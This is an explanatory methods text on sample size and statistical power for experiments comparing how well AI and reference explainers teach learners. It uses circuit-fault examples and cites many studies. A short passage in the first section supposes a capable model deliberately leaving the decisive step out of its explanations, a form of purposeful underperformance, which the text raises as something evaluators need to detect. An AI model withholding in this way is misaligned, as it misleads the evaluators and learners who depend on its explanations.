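# Statistical power for detecting explanation shortfalls across noisy learners

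## What an explanation shortfall is and how learners reveal it

An AI system can be good at a task and bad at explaining it. An evaluator can check for this directly by having some learners study the system's explanations and others study explanations from a source of similar skill, then testing everyone without help. Learners differ a great deal from one another, so a study can easily miss a real gap between the two groups, or show a gap that the explanations didn't cause.

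Suppose a model can find the faulty gate in an electrical circuit, and ten adults who know no electronics want to learn to do the same. Five read the model's explanations of some worked circuits, and the other five read explanations of the same circuits by an engineer who finds faults about as reliably as the model. The evaluator then tests all ten on new circuits without the explanations. The learners who read the model's explanations average 65 percent correct, and those who read the engineer's average 70 percent.

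In this case the model and the engineer are both explainers: an explainer is the person, text or AI system whose explanations learners receive. A learner is a person or model that receives explanations and then takes the test alone. The engineer serves as a reference explainer, meaning an explainer of comparable skill at the task who sets the standard. Comparable skill matters, because an engineer who knew far more than the model would produce a gap that came from knowledge and had little to do with explaining. The explanation shortfall, or transfer deficit, is a difference of two mean test scores, in percentage points:

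shortfall = mean score of learners taught by reference explainers − mean score of learners taught by the tested explainer

A positive value means the tested explainer teaches worse. The true shortfall is the difference we would see if every possible learner could try both explainers, starting fresh with each. A study gives only an estimate of it, here 5 points.

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, ran a trial similar to this one. A program learned a strategy for locating circuit faults, language models explained it in words, and 144 people learned from those explanations, from short expert-written ones, or from practice alone. All of them then answered 15 test items on circuits and two related kinds of problem. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of them, although language models acting as judges had rated the machine-written explanations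 above the hand-made templates of earlier studies. In the experiments of *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), users' quality ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped them. Since ratings from models or people may not show whether an explanation helps, there is reason to test learners directly, even though it is expensive.

Shortfalls are worth looking for because models that solve problems well do not always teach well. *Is your multimodal large language model a good science tutor?* (2025) found that good tutoring required some problem-solving ability, but that this ability was not sufficient. One small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, solved problems well and tutored badly. *MathTutorBench* (2025) reports a trade-off in which high solving accuracy often goes with weak teaching. Both papers rely on automatic scoring of the teaching, which the circuit trial gives some reason to distrust. In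 *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) used weaker models, which are closer to learners. They gave these models the opening parts of reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its answer, and recorded how often the weaker models then reached the right answer. The most accurate of the 12 reasoning models that wrote the traces ranked second to last. The pattern was loose, though, since the model in first place was also among the most accurate.

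A capable model might also solve the problem but deliberately leave the decisive step out of its explanation. Low learner scores alone don't distinguish withholding from other causes, and what we can infer about it from a shortfall depends on the reference explainers.

### Doing the task and predicting the model

A test can ask learners to do the task themselves, as the circuit test does, or to predict what the model would do. Simulatability is how well a learner can predict a model's outputs after seeing its explanations, and it is the more natural measure when the learner will supervise the model rather than replace it. *ConSim* (2025) has the learner read a description of the task, then study examples with the model's outputs and perhaps explanations, and finally predict the outputs on new examples. In a variant called counterfactual simulation, the learner sees one input with its output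 and explanation, then predicts what the model will do on an altered version of that input.

Suppose an evaluator picks test items so that the model gets half of them wrong. A learner who always gives the correct answer will then predict the model's answer only half the time. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, balanced their items this way and used language models as learners. Given only the task description and the names of the possible answers, with no examples or explanations, the learners still predicted the model's answers more than 70 percent of the time on several datasets. They seem to have been solving the task and making some of the same mistakes as the model. A high simulatability score therefore means little until one subtracts the score the learner would get without the explanation.

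*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) does subtract it. Across 18 models, explanations raised the accuracy of model learners by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations of the same answer by other models, even stronger ones. This complicates the choice of a reference explainer. Any explainer equally good at the task can serve as a reference for task learning, but in simulatability the reference has to explain another model's behaviour and may start at a disadvantage. A tested model could therefore beat its references and still explain itself poorly.

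Learners have to answer unaided, whichever question is on the test. In a school experiment, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that access to a plain GPT-4 chatbot raised practice performance by 48 percent, but after it was removed, the same students did 17 percent worse than students who had never had it. The timing of the test matters too. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly allowed or forbade AI tools while 211 undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic. The students with AI scored 7.2 points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. An evaluator who wants to claim that learners learned less has to decide beforehand which of these times counts.

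### How differences between learners hide or imitate a shortfall

In the circuit example, the evaluator would normally assign learners to explainers at random, for instance by shuffling a list. Random assignment prevents quick learners from systematically ending up with one explainer. The two groups can still differ in any single study, and with ten people they may be quite unequal.

The scores in the table below are invented. The second column shows what each learner would score after the engineer's explanations, on a test long enough for luck with particular questions to even out. The third column shows what the evaluator sees if the model is 5 points worse than the engineer for every learner, and learners A, C, E, G and I happen to get the model. The last column shows what the evaluator sees if the model teaches exactly as well as the engineer, and learners B, D, F, H and J happen to get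 it.

| Learner | Score after the engineer's explanations | Model really 5 points worse: observed score | Model equally good: observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 85 (model) | 90 (engineer) |
| B | 84 | 84 (engineer) | 84 (model) |
| C | 78 | 73 (model) | 78 (engineer) |
| D | 74 | 74 (engineer) | 74 (model) |
| E | 70 | 65 (model) | 70 (engineer) |
| F | 66 | 66 (engineer) | 66 (model) |
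| G | 62 | 57 (model) | 62 (engineer) |
| H | 56 | 56 (engineer) | 56 (model) |
| I | 50 | 45 (model) | 50 (engineer) |
| J | 45 | 45 (engineer) | 45 (model) |
| Mean, engineer's group | | 65 | 70 |
| Mean, model's group | | 65 | 65 |
| Observed shortfall | | 0 | 5 |

The third column shows no shortfall although there is a real one of 5 points, and the last column shows a shortfall of 5 points where there is none. Neither error was caused by cheating or a faulty shuffle.

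Variance measures how much learners differ, as the average squared distance of their scores from the mean. For the second column it is 191, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 14 points. A learner's true score is the average they would get over an endless supply of similar questions, and learner variance is the variance of true scores between learners who received the same explanations. Real test scores vary more than true scores because a short test adds luck. Contractor and Reyes measured a gain of 7.2 points, which equals 0.28 standard deviations, so the standard deviation was about 26 points. Their test had five questions, so one lucky guess added 20 points, and much of that spread must come from the test rather than the students.

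The standard error is the typical distance between a study's estimate and the truth. For the ten learners, it can be calculated by going through all 252 ways to divide them into two groups of five. Across these divisions, the observed shortfall differs from the true one with a standard deviation of about 9 points, which is larger than the 5-point shortfall the evaluator is trying to detect. In practice, an evaluator sees only one division and has to estimate the standard error from the spread of scores within the groups.

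Researchers limit false discoveries by fixing a significance level, usually 5 percent, which is the share of studies in which they would report a difference if there were none. If the estimates follow a bell curve, this means reporting only gaps larger than 1.96 standard errors, here about 18 points. When the model and the engineer are equally good, 12 of the 252 divisions give a gap that large in either direction, just under 5 percent. An evaluator who happens to get one of the six that put the model behind will report a shortfall that does not exist, which statisticians call a type I error or false positive.

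The opposite mistake, missing a real shortfall, is called a type II error or false negative. Power is the probability of detecting a shortfall of a stated size if it exists. J-PAL's *Essentials of Sample Size and Power* (2023), teaching material from a research centre that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, gives 80 percent as the conventional target, which still means missing such a shortfall one time in five. In the circuit study, when the model really is 5 points worse, only 20 of the 252 divisions show it more than 18 points behind, so the power is about 8 percent, far below the target.

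Power always refers to a particular size of shortfall, so it is often easier to ask what size a given study could detect. The minimum detectable deficit is the smallest shortfall that the study detects with 80 percent power. MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* illustrates this with a bell curve of possible estimates, shifted until 80 percent of it lies beyond 1.96 standard errors. For the ten learners, the curve has to be centered at about 26 points. That study would detect a model whose explanations were nearly useless but would usually miss smaller shortfalls. The number of learners needed to reduce the minimum detectable deficit to 5 points can be calculated.

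A study may find "no significant difference" because there is none or because its power was too low to detect one. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help on mathematics skills* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) spread 274 learners over three kinds of help and four subjects and found no significant difference between ChatGPT's hints and those of human tutors. That finding is weaker than the equivalence claimed in the title. An interval is more informative. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) compared a supervised AI tutor with human tutors in UK classrooms and put the AI's students 5.5 points ahead on a new topic, with an interval from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 ahead. A gap of the size at issue here may well be real in that trial, but the data are also compatible with no gap.

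### Faults that more learners do not cure

Testing more learners shrinks the standard error and gives a more stable estimate of whatever the test measures. If the test is faulty, the estimate from a large study will be wrong even though it is precise.

The most common fault is a ceiling effect. When the questions are so easy that most learners in both groups get nearly all of them right, the scores bunch at the top and hide differences in understanding. The engineer's learners average 97 and the model's 96, a shortfall of 1 point, but questions on harder circuits would show a shortfall of 5 or more. A floor effect hides differences when the questions are too hard for everyone. On four-option questions, both groups then guess and average about 25 percent.

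Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect*, simulated how scores bunching at the top or bottom of a scale affects standard statistical tests. Bias and uncertainty generally grew with the bunching, but in the worst cases the inference became more biased and more certain at once. They also recount a dispute in psychology over a failed replication, which one side blamed on a ceiling. Several researchers reanalysed the data but did not agree on how to show whether a ceiling was responsible. It is much easier to try the questions on a few learners first. Pardos and Bhandari found ceiling effects in a pilot with 77 participants and designed their larger study partly to remedy them.

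Rescaling the scores afterwards helps only partly. Mayne and colleagues divide each gain by the room left for improvement, so a rise from 90 to 95 percent counts as half of what was possible. This adjustment is fair on average, but they note that the result becomes more variable when there is little room for improvement.

Answer leakage is harder to spot because it produces good scores. Roytburg and colleagues give the example of a trace that consists only of "the answer is 5", which is short and free of repetition but explains nothing. If the test repeats problems that the explanations covered, learners who remember the answers do well without having learned the method. This hides a shortfall when the tested explainer leaks answers and creates one when a reference explainer does. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) found that the tutoring models with the largest gains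 in students' solve rates also gave away many solutions.

In simulatability tests, even a trivial explanation can leak the model's answer, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) argues for removing explanations at test time. Removing them is not always enough. In some of their experiments, Poché and colleagues replaced answer names such as "surgeon" with neutral labels, so that the model learners could not simply solve the task and had to work out what each label meant from the examples and explanations. They then added a dummy explanation that only named the occupation behind each label. It beat every genuine method of the same type, even though it conveyed nothing about how the model reached its decisions. They recommend including such a dummy whenever a study hides the labels, because an explainer that cannot outscore it has not been shown to explain anything.

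## How many learners are needed to detect a given shortfall

With ten learners, the circuit study could reliably detect only shortfalls of about 26 points or more. The number of learners needed to detect a 5-point shortfall depends on how much a single learner's score varies, because that determines how much a group's average varies.

Learner variance covers only the differences between true scores, and a short test adds luck on top. To measure the luck, score each item as 100 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A learner with a true score of 70 never gets exactly 70 on a single item, and the average squared distance between the single answers and the true score is the single-item variance. Luck partly evens out over a test, so averaging 20 items leaves a twentieth of that variance:

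variance of a learner's score = learner variance + single-item variance / number of items

Suppose the evaluator recruits a larger group of adults whose true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The test has 20 items, and the single-item standard deviation is 45 points. The learner variance is 15² = 225, and the item variance averaged over the test is 45²/20 = 101.25. A learner's score therefore has a variance of 225 + 101.25 = 326.25, or a standard deviation of about 18 points.

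The average of a group of n learners has a variance of 326.25 / n. The estimated shortfall is the difference between two such averages, and since chance affects the two groups separately, their variances add up:

standard error = √(2 × variance of a learner's score / learners per group)

For 80 percent power, 80 percent of studies must land above the threshold of 1.96 standard errors. The true shortfall then has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because 80 percent of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So the true shortfall must equal at least 2.8 standard errors. Solving for the number of learners gives

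learners per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of a learner's score / shortfall²

For a shortfall of 5 points this is 2 × 7.84 × 326.25 / 25 = 204.6, so the evaluator needs 205 learners per group, or 410 in all. A shortfall of 10 points needs 52 per group, because the formula divides by the square of the shortfall. These numbers are slightly too low, because they come from the bell curve and the evaluator has to estimate the variance from the same data. A t-test allows for this and needs about one more learner per group.

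The formula also gives the smallest deficit a trial of a given size can reliably detect. This minimum is 2.8 standard errors, or about 10 points with 50 learners per group. If the 144 learners in the circuit trial by Ai and colleagues were divided equally among its three groups and varied as much as in this example, its 15-item test could reliably detect a difference of about 11 points between two groups. Its finding of no significant difference therefore does not rule out a shortfall of 5 points.

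### Where the inputs come from

The single-item figure comes almost entirely from scoring answers as right or wrong. If learners average 65 percent, single answers have a total variance of 65 × 35 = 2,275. Subtracting the learner variance of 225 leaves 2,050, whose square root is 45.3. With an average of 70 percent, the figure would be 43.3, which hardly changes the result.

The learner standard deviation of 15 is harder to estimate. *Power contours* (Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues, 2019) splits the variance of scores in the same way and estimates both parts from existing data. In one data set, 504 people each made 100 choices in the Iowa Gambling Task, which involves drawing cards from four decks and discovering that two of them pay better. The chance of choosing a good deck had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between people, and single choices had a standard deviation of 47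 points within a person. These figures are very close to the 15 and 45 in the circuit example. But nobody taught these people anything, so the match shows little more than that 15 is plausible.

Contractor and Reyes's experiment with undergraduates provides a rough second check on the inputs of the circuit example. Scores on their five-question test had a standard deviation of about 26 points. For a test of that length, the inputs give √(225 + 2,025 / 5), or about 25 points. This comparison checks only the total variance, so a larger learner variance and a smaller single-item variance would fit equally well.

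The number of learners needed also depends on who takes part. Bürki and Vasishth (2024), in *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power*, compared a picture-naming experiment run in a laboratory with the same experiment run online, with 45 speakers in each. They point out that every design loses power when people are less consistent from one trial to the next, while larger differences between people in their average level mainly hurt studies that compare separate groups, as the circuit study does. They conclude that online studies of this kind need noticeably larger samples. They measured response times rather than test scores, but an evaluator who recruits online would be wise to allow for a wider spread of learners too. The circuit study needs 127 learners per group if the learner standard deviation is 10 points, and 315 if it is 20. A pilot study would have to be fairly large to distinguish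 these two cases.

### More learners or more items

Longer tests reduce the random error in each learner's score, so fewer learners are needed to detect the same shortfall. The table applies the formula to tests of different lengths.

| Items per learner | Learners per group, 5-point shortfall | Learners per group, 10-point shortfall | Answers collected in all, 5-point shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
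| 5 | 396 | 99 | 3,960 |
| 10 | 269 | 68 | 5,380 |
| 20 | 205 | 52 | 8,200 |
| 50 | 167 | 42 | 16,700 |
| 100 | 154 | 39 | 30,800 |
| Endless | 142 | 36 | – |

Lengthening the test from 5 items to 20 reduces the number of learners needed by almost half. Going from 20 to 100 reduces it by only a quarter and requires nearly four times as many answers in total. Even an endless test would require 142 learners per group, because learners would still differ if each were measured perfectly. Having every learner taught by both explainers would remove much of that remaining variance, but the first explainer could affect the scores measured after the second.

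Baker and colleagues found the same pattern in the gambling data by repeatedly drawing random subsets of people and choices. Raising the number of choices from 5 to 40 cut the number of people needed for the same power from about 400 to about 200, but raising it from 40 to 100 helped very little. The number of trials mattered in all eight of their data sets, because variance within a person was always larger than variance between people. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint*, which compares the habits of different branches of psychology, concludes that adding people gives the greatest power. These findings are compatible because extra items help a great deal when there are few of them, but only extra learners can keep raising power.

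The best compromise depends on costs. Suppose that reading the explanations takes a learner 30 minutes and each test item takes one minute. The total time is smallest when the number of items equals

√(teaching time / time per item) × single-item standard deviation / learner standard deviation

which here is √30 × 3, or about 16 items. A 20-item test is nearly as good, at about 171 hours of learners' time per group. A 100-item test would take about 334 hours to reach the same power, even though it needs fewer people.

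All of this assumes that items measure the same thing from the start of the test to the end. That assumption failed in the gambling task, where people preferred the bad decks at first and the good ones later. So when Baker and colleagues kept the choices in their original order, the power to detect any preference fell to near zero at around 60 choices before rising again. A study of explanations could have a similar problem if learners get tired or work out the method during a long test.

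### Pretests, stricter thresholds and showing that there is no shortfall

An evaluator can also give learners a pretest before they see any explanations. Learners who do well on it will probably do well on the final test whoever teaches them, and the analysis can subtract this predictable part of their final scores. If the two tests have a correlation of r, a fraction 1 − r² of the variance in final scores remains. With a correlation of 0.7, that is 51 percent, so the circuit study needs about 105 learners per group instead of 205.

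A correlation of 0.7 is close to the best case. Differences in true scores account for 225 of the 326.25 units of variance in a 20-item score, or 69 percent, so two 20-item tests that measured exactly the same true scores would correlate at 0.69. For adults who know no electronics, 0.7 looks optimistic, since most of them would be guessing on a pretest about circuits. The evaluator would have to use a different pretest, perhaps one of general reasoning. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number needed to 154 per group, and a correlation of 0.3 reduces it only to 187. A pretest is still cheap compared with recruiting another fifty people.

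A stricter significance level requires more learners. Some researchers want to use 0.005 instead of 0.05 to reduce false discoveries. The threshold then rises from 1.96 to 2.81 standard errors, and the multiplier from (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84 to (2.81 + 0.84)² = 13.3. Without a pretest, the circuit study would need about 348 learners per group, 70 percent more than at 0.05.

A finding of no significant difference can't establish that the model teaches as well as the engineer. An evaluator who wants to show this needs an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the two explainers differ by at least 5 points in one direction or the other. The evaluator may claim equivalence only if the data rule out both possibilities, using a one-sided test for each at the 5 percent level, with a threshold of 1.645 standard errors. When the explainers are in fact equally good, the test can still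 fail if the estimate is too far off in either direction. The permitted failure rate of 20 percent is therefore split into 10 percent on each side, which raises the 0.84 used for 80 percent power to 1.28. The multiplier is (1.645 + 1.28)² = 8.56, and the study needs about 224 learners per group.

If the evaluator doesn't mind the model teaching better than the engineer, one of the two tests is enough and the number falls to about 162 learners per group. Both figures assume that the true difference is zero. If the model is actually 2 points worse, only 3 points separate the true difference from the 5-point limit, and even the one-sided test needs about 450 learners per group.

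### Test items are a sample too

The calculation so far assumes the shortfall is the same on every item, which is unlikely. The model might explain simple chains of gates as well as the engineer does but be much worse at explaining circuits where one output feeds several gates. If the evaluator happens to pick many of these circuits, the shortfall will look large, and adding learners won't correct this because they all answer the same questions.

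Suppose the true shortfall averages 5 points over all the circuits the evaluator might have used, but varies from circuit to circuit with a standard deviation of 10. If it follows a bell curve, the model's learners actually do better on about 31 percent of circuits. The choice of items then adds a second term to the standard error:

standard error² = 2 × variance of a learner's score / learners per group + variance of the shortfall across items / number of items

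With 205 learners per group and 20 items, the first term is about 3.2 and the second is 100 / 20 = 5. The standard error rises from 1.8 to 2.9 points, and a study planned for 80 percent power has only about 42 percent. Adding learners shrinks the first term toward zero but leaves the second at 5, so the standard error can't fall below 2.24 points and power can't rise above 61 percent.

With fewer than 32 items, the test cannot reach 80 percent power, however many learners take part. With 32 items, it needs more than 9,000 learners per group. That number falls to about 800 with 40 items, about 340 with 60 and about 225 with 100. The earlier advice that 16 to 20 items are the most economical therefore holds only if the shortfall hardly differs between items.

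Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2016), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give power formulas for many designs of this kind, along with a web application that does the arithmetic. They call both participants and items random factors, meaning that those in the study stand for others the researcher might have used. The two factors are crossed when every participant responds to every item. They are crossed in the circuit study, where each learner is assigned to one explainer and both groups share the same items. The formula codes the two groups as +1 and −1, so the standard deviation of 10 points between items must be entered as 5. They also use a t distribution to account for estimating the variation from only a few items. This lowers the ceiling for 20 items from 61 to about 56 percent and raises the minimum number of items from 32 to 34.

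Ignoring the variation between items also makes false positives more common. Suppose a model is as good as the engineer on average over all circuits, but the difference between them varies from circuit to circuit, again with a standard deviation of 10 points. An evaluator who computes the standard error from the learners alone will report a significant difference in about 22 percent of studies with 205 learners per group, and in about 63 percent with 2,000 per group. Adding learners gives a more precise estimate of the difference on the 20 circuits in the study, which the evaluator mistakes for a difference over all circuits.

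*Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (Frossard and Renaud, 2020) illustrates the problem with an absurd example. Many laboratories each choose some pictures and measure how fast people respond to them. Each laboratory then compares response times for pictures whose file size is an odd number of bytes with those for pictures whose file size is even. With enough participants, nearly every laboratory will find a significant difference, half of them in favour of odd sizes and half in favour of even ones. This happens because the pictures in one group are always slightly easier by chance, and a large enough sample of people makes even a slight difference significant.

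Coleman described this mistake in 1964, and Clark's 1973 paper persuaded psycholinguists to take it seriously. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with words as items and found that in extreme cases the usual tests gave at least ten times as many false positives as they should. Other fields were slower to respond. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) reported that social psychologists seldom allowed for the sampling of stimuli, despite numerous warnings.

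The usual remedy is a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates separately how much learners differ and how much items differ. The model has to let the shortfall vary from item to item. Letting only difficulty vary isn't enough, because an item's difficulty affects both groups alike and cancels out. Frossard and Renaud recount that Fisher and colleagues retracted a 2015 paper on hormone levels and preferences for make-up solely because their model lacked terms of this sort, and adding them seriously changed the significance of the main result.

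Sometimes the items aren't a sample. If every technician has to pass the same fixed exam, the evaluator may care only about the shortfall on that exam. In that case the simpler formula is correct, but the conclusion applies only to that exam. Wolsiefer notes that for implicit measures in psychology, an analysis that ignores variation between stimuli supports claims about other people, but only with exactly the same stimuli.

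The research-methods blog Data Colada has a different objection to the standard advice. It argues that papers recommending dozens or hundreds of stimuli have paid little attention to how researchers choose them and tacitly assume that any set is representative. It would rather have researchers make sure that their stimuli have an effect for the reason they suppose. This is a fair point about tests of explanations too. A hundred circuits generated from one template are hardly a sample of all circuits, and if learners can solve them by copying a worked example, the number of items is irrelevant. But if the shortfall differs even between carefully chosen items, the average over 20 of them is still uncertain.

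An evaluator can use many items and still keep each test short by giving separate sets of learners separate sets of items, a design that Judd and colleagues describe. With a bank of 400 circuits divided into 20 tests of 20 items, and each test used equally often in both groups, the contribution of the items falls from 5 to 0.25. The circuit study then needs about 223 learners per group, only 18 more than if the shortfall were the same everywhere. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) reports a similar result for people who judge machine-written summaries. For a given budget, collecting one judgement on each of many summaries gave more power than several judgements on each of a few. For most studies of explanations, writing more items is probably the easiest improvement. Where the learners are models, the evaluator can also run them repeatedly on the same items, which reduces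 the luck in each answer but not the variation between items.

### Estimating power by simulation

The formulas assume bell curves, equal groups and a simple comparison of averages. Real studies often have learners who drop out, scores that pile up near 100 or an analysis that no formula covers. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) recommend simulation for such cases in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. Their field is natural language processing, but the method is general. The evaluator writes a program that generates data under stated assumptions, analyses it exactly as planned for the real data and counts how often the analysis succeeds. For the circuit study, the program would run as follows.

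1. Set the average score, the true shortfall, the learner variance, and how much difficulty and shortfall vary between items.
2. Draw 20 items at random, each with its own difficulty and its own shortfall.
3. Draw 205 learners for each group, each with their own ability.
4. For every learner and item, work out the chance of a right answer and draw a right or wrong answer with that chance.
5. Run the planned significance test, and count a success if p is at most 0.05 and the estimate has the right sign.
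6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times. The share of successes is the power.

An estimate of 80 percent is typically off by about 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 repetitions and by about 0.4 with 10,000. Card and colleagues report that all their simulations took minutes on a laptop.

The hard part of a power calculation is choosing the assumptions. To simulate people rating machine-written text, Card and colleagues needed seven quantities: the baseline, the effect size, two variances between raters (overall and in how they respond to the systems), the same two variances for items, and the remaining variance. Card and colleagues estimated these from a few large data sets because published papers rarely report them. They then simulated the most common design in their field, with three raters and 100 items. Under typical variance, it was underpowered unless the true difference was at least 20 points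 on a 100-point scale. Even under low variance, it could not reliably detect a 5-point difference, and doing so took ten or more ratings per item. The study used ratings, but the problem is similar in scale for test scores. Since the right inputs are unknown, Card and colleagues advise computing power for a range of them.

Writing the program also reveals assumptions that are easy to miss in a formula. If the engineer's learners average 70 with a standard deviation of 15, a bell curve puts about 2 percent of them above the maximum score of 100. The engineer has to decide how the program treats those impossible scores, and the choice would matter a good deal in a group that averaged 90.

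The same program can check the analysis if the evaluator sets the true shortfall to zero and counts how often the test still reports a difference. Steen and Markert did this for ratings of summaries. They simulated systems of equal quality, with 100 documents and three judgements per summary, and varied only the number of judges, from 3 to 300. Standard tests that ignored which judgements came from the same person produced up to eight times as many false positives as they should, and having fewer judges made this worse.

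The same mistake is possible in the circuit study, which collects 4,100 answers per group. Answers from the same learner tend to be right or wrong together, so the 4,100 answers carry only as much information as about 1,400 independent ones. Even if the shortfall is the same on every item, an evaluator who treated all the answers as independent would report a difference in about 25 percent of studies where none exists.

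### Why small studies exaggerate

Low power makes a study more likely to miss a real shortfall, and it also exaggerates the shortfalls the study does detect. Suppose the evaluator has only 20 learners per group and the true shortfall is 5 points on every item. The standard error is 5.7 points, so only estimates above 11.2 points are significant. The study has about a 14 percent chance of producing a significant estimate, which would be more than twice the true shortfall and about 14 points on average. With about 100 learners per group, power is 50 percent and the average significant estimate is about 7 points.

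Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the average factor by which significant results overestimate an effect the exaggeration ratio, or type M (magnitude) error. A type S (sign) error is a significant result with the wrong sign, such as a finding that the model teaches better when it actually teaches worse. At 80 percent power, the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12 and wrong signs practically never occur. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50 percent, and wrong signs become common below about 10 percent.

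Their main example is a study of 2,972 Americans which found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a girl as their first child. The standard error was 3.3 points, so only differences above about 6.5 points could be significant. Other research on sex ratios had typically found differences of around 1 point, with a range of less than 0.3 to about 2 points for factors such as race and parental age, and as much as 3 under poverty and famine. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from this study would exaggerate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19 percent of the time. A sample of nearly 3,000 people was far too small to study a difference of that size.

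An evaluator who plans a study around the shortfall found in a small pilot may recruit too few learners. If the pilot found a significant shortfall of 14 points, putting 14 into the formula gives 27 learners per group. If the true shortfall is 5 points, a study of that size has a power of about 17 percent. It will probably find no significant shortfall, and the evaluator may take this as a failure to replicate when both studies were too small. Gelman and Carlin advise taking the assumed effect from outside evidence, such as the wider literature, and never from the estimate in hand. Card and colleagues warn against computing a study's power afterwards from its own result.

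Gelman and Carlin are also wary of the other common practice, planning for the smallest effect that would matter, because that effect may be larger than any that is likely to exist. An evaluator who chooses 5 points because smaller shortfalls are unimportant has a good reason, but that reason is not evidence of how large the shortfall is. If the model is really 2 points worse, detecting that with 80 percent power would take about 1,280 learners per group. Gelman has doubts about the whole framework, and in *More on my paper with John Carlin* (2016) he writes that he would not typically use these tools in his own work, because they still sort results by statistical significance. That sorting causes the exaggeration, so an evaluator who publishes every estimate with its interval, significant or not, gives readers figures that are right on average, even if each is imprecise.

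## Teaching each learner once or several times

The circuit study needs 410 learners to detect a 5-point shortfall, mostly because learners differ so much. The evaluator can reduce the effect of these differences by having every learner study with both explainers and comparing each learner's two scores. Someone who learns quickly will probably do well after both, so their quickness hardly affects the difference between their scores.

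This is a within-subject, or crossover, design, whereas the circuit study so far has been between-subject. Medical researchers often use crossovers, and Koner (2024), in *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials*, traces them to farm experiments in the mid-nineteenth century. Most of the theory comes from drug trials, and some of its assumptions suit drugs better than explanations.

### How the second score reduces the number of learners

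A learner's score after being taught by an explainer is the sum of their general ability, the explainer's effect on that learner, and luck with the test items. Subtracting the same learner's scores after two explainers removes general ability, which is the same in both, but leaves the variation from the explainers' effects on that learner and from luck.

One is the individual explainer effect, meaning how much more a particular learner gains from the engineer than from the model. It averages 5 points in the example, but it might be 15 for one learner and −5 for another. The other is luck, which enters twice because there are two tests, and good luck on one doesn't offset bad luck on the other. So

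variance of a learner's difference = variance of the individual explainer effect + 2 × single-item variance / number of items

Suppose the individual explainer effect has a standard deviation of 10 points. With two tests of 20 items, the variance of a learner's difference is 100 + 2 × 2,025 / 20 = 302.5. Each learner now supplies a complete comparison, so the formula for the number of learners loses its factor of 2:

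learners in all = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of a learner's difference / shortfall²

Detecting a 5-point difference requires 7.84 × 302.5 / 25 = 94.9 learners, so 95 learners can give the same power as 410. A t-test requires about two more.

Shi and Ye (2023), in *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials*, reduce this comparison to a ratio. If each learner's two scores have a correlation of ρ, and scores vary equally after both explainers, a crossover needs (1 − ρ) / 2 times as many learners as separate groups. Collecting two scores from each learner halves the number needed, and a positive correlation reduces it further. In the circuit example, true scores after the two explainers correlate at 0.78, but luck on the tests lowers the correlation between observed scores to 0.54. The ratio is then 0.23, which again gives 95 learners.

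The saving in time is smaller, because each learner studies and takes a test twice. If each session has 30 minutes of reading and 20 minutes of testing, the crossover takes 158 hours of learners' time, compared with 342 hours for separate groups.

The least certain input is the 10-point standard deviation in how much learners truly lose with the model. If everyone lost exactly 5 points, 64 learners would be enough, but with a standard deviation of 20 points the study would need 189. The corresponding quantity in medicine is the patient-by-treatment interaction, which *Crossover trials, degrees of freedom, the carryover problem and its dual* (Senn and Hildebrand, 1991) describes as a neglected problem. A single pair of scores per learner cannot separate this variation from luck. The evaluator can plan a study without separating the two, because a pilot in which some learners try both explainers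 directly gives the standard deviation of the differences, which is about 17 points in this example.

Longer tests are also more useful in a crossover. Going from 20 to 100 items per test reduces the number of learners needed from 95 to 45, compared with a drop from 410 to 308 with separate groups. With 30 minutes of teaching, the most efficient test length rises from 16 items to about 35.

A crossover still leaves uncertainty from sampling items, although it spreads each comparison over two tests, or 40 circuits. If the shortfall varies between circuits with a standard deviation of 10 points, 95 learners give only about 55 percent power, and reaching 80 percent takes about 440 learners.

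### Practice looks like better teaching

Suppose all 95 learners study with the engineer first and the model second. By the second test they are used to the format and have already looked for faults in 20 circuits, which adds 3 points to their scores whoever teaches them. They average 70 after the engineer and 65 + 3 = 68 after the model, so the shortfall appears to be 2 points. If everyone starts with the model instead, the scores are 65 after the model and 73 after the engineer, and the shortfall appears to be 8 points. Testing more learners won't fix this, because the data from the first order would look the same if practice had no effect and the shortfall really were 2 points, and likewise for the second order and 8 points. *Chapter 12 Crossover trials*, from an online textbook, illustrates the problem with headache drugs. If every patient takes drug A before drug B and the weather changes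 in between, nobody can tell whether the drug or the weather made the difference.

Counterbalancing solves this problem. The evaluator randomly picks half of the learners to start with the engineer and the other half to start with the model. The engineer's lead is 5 − 3 = 2 points in one half and 5 + 3 = 8 in the other, so the average is 5. Shi and Ye prove that this works for a practice effect of any size, as long as the first explainer doesn't affect the second score. If the shortfall differs between sessions, the study estimates the average of the two.

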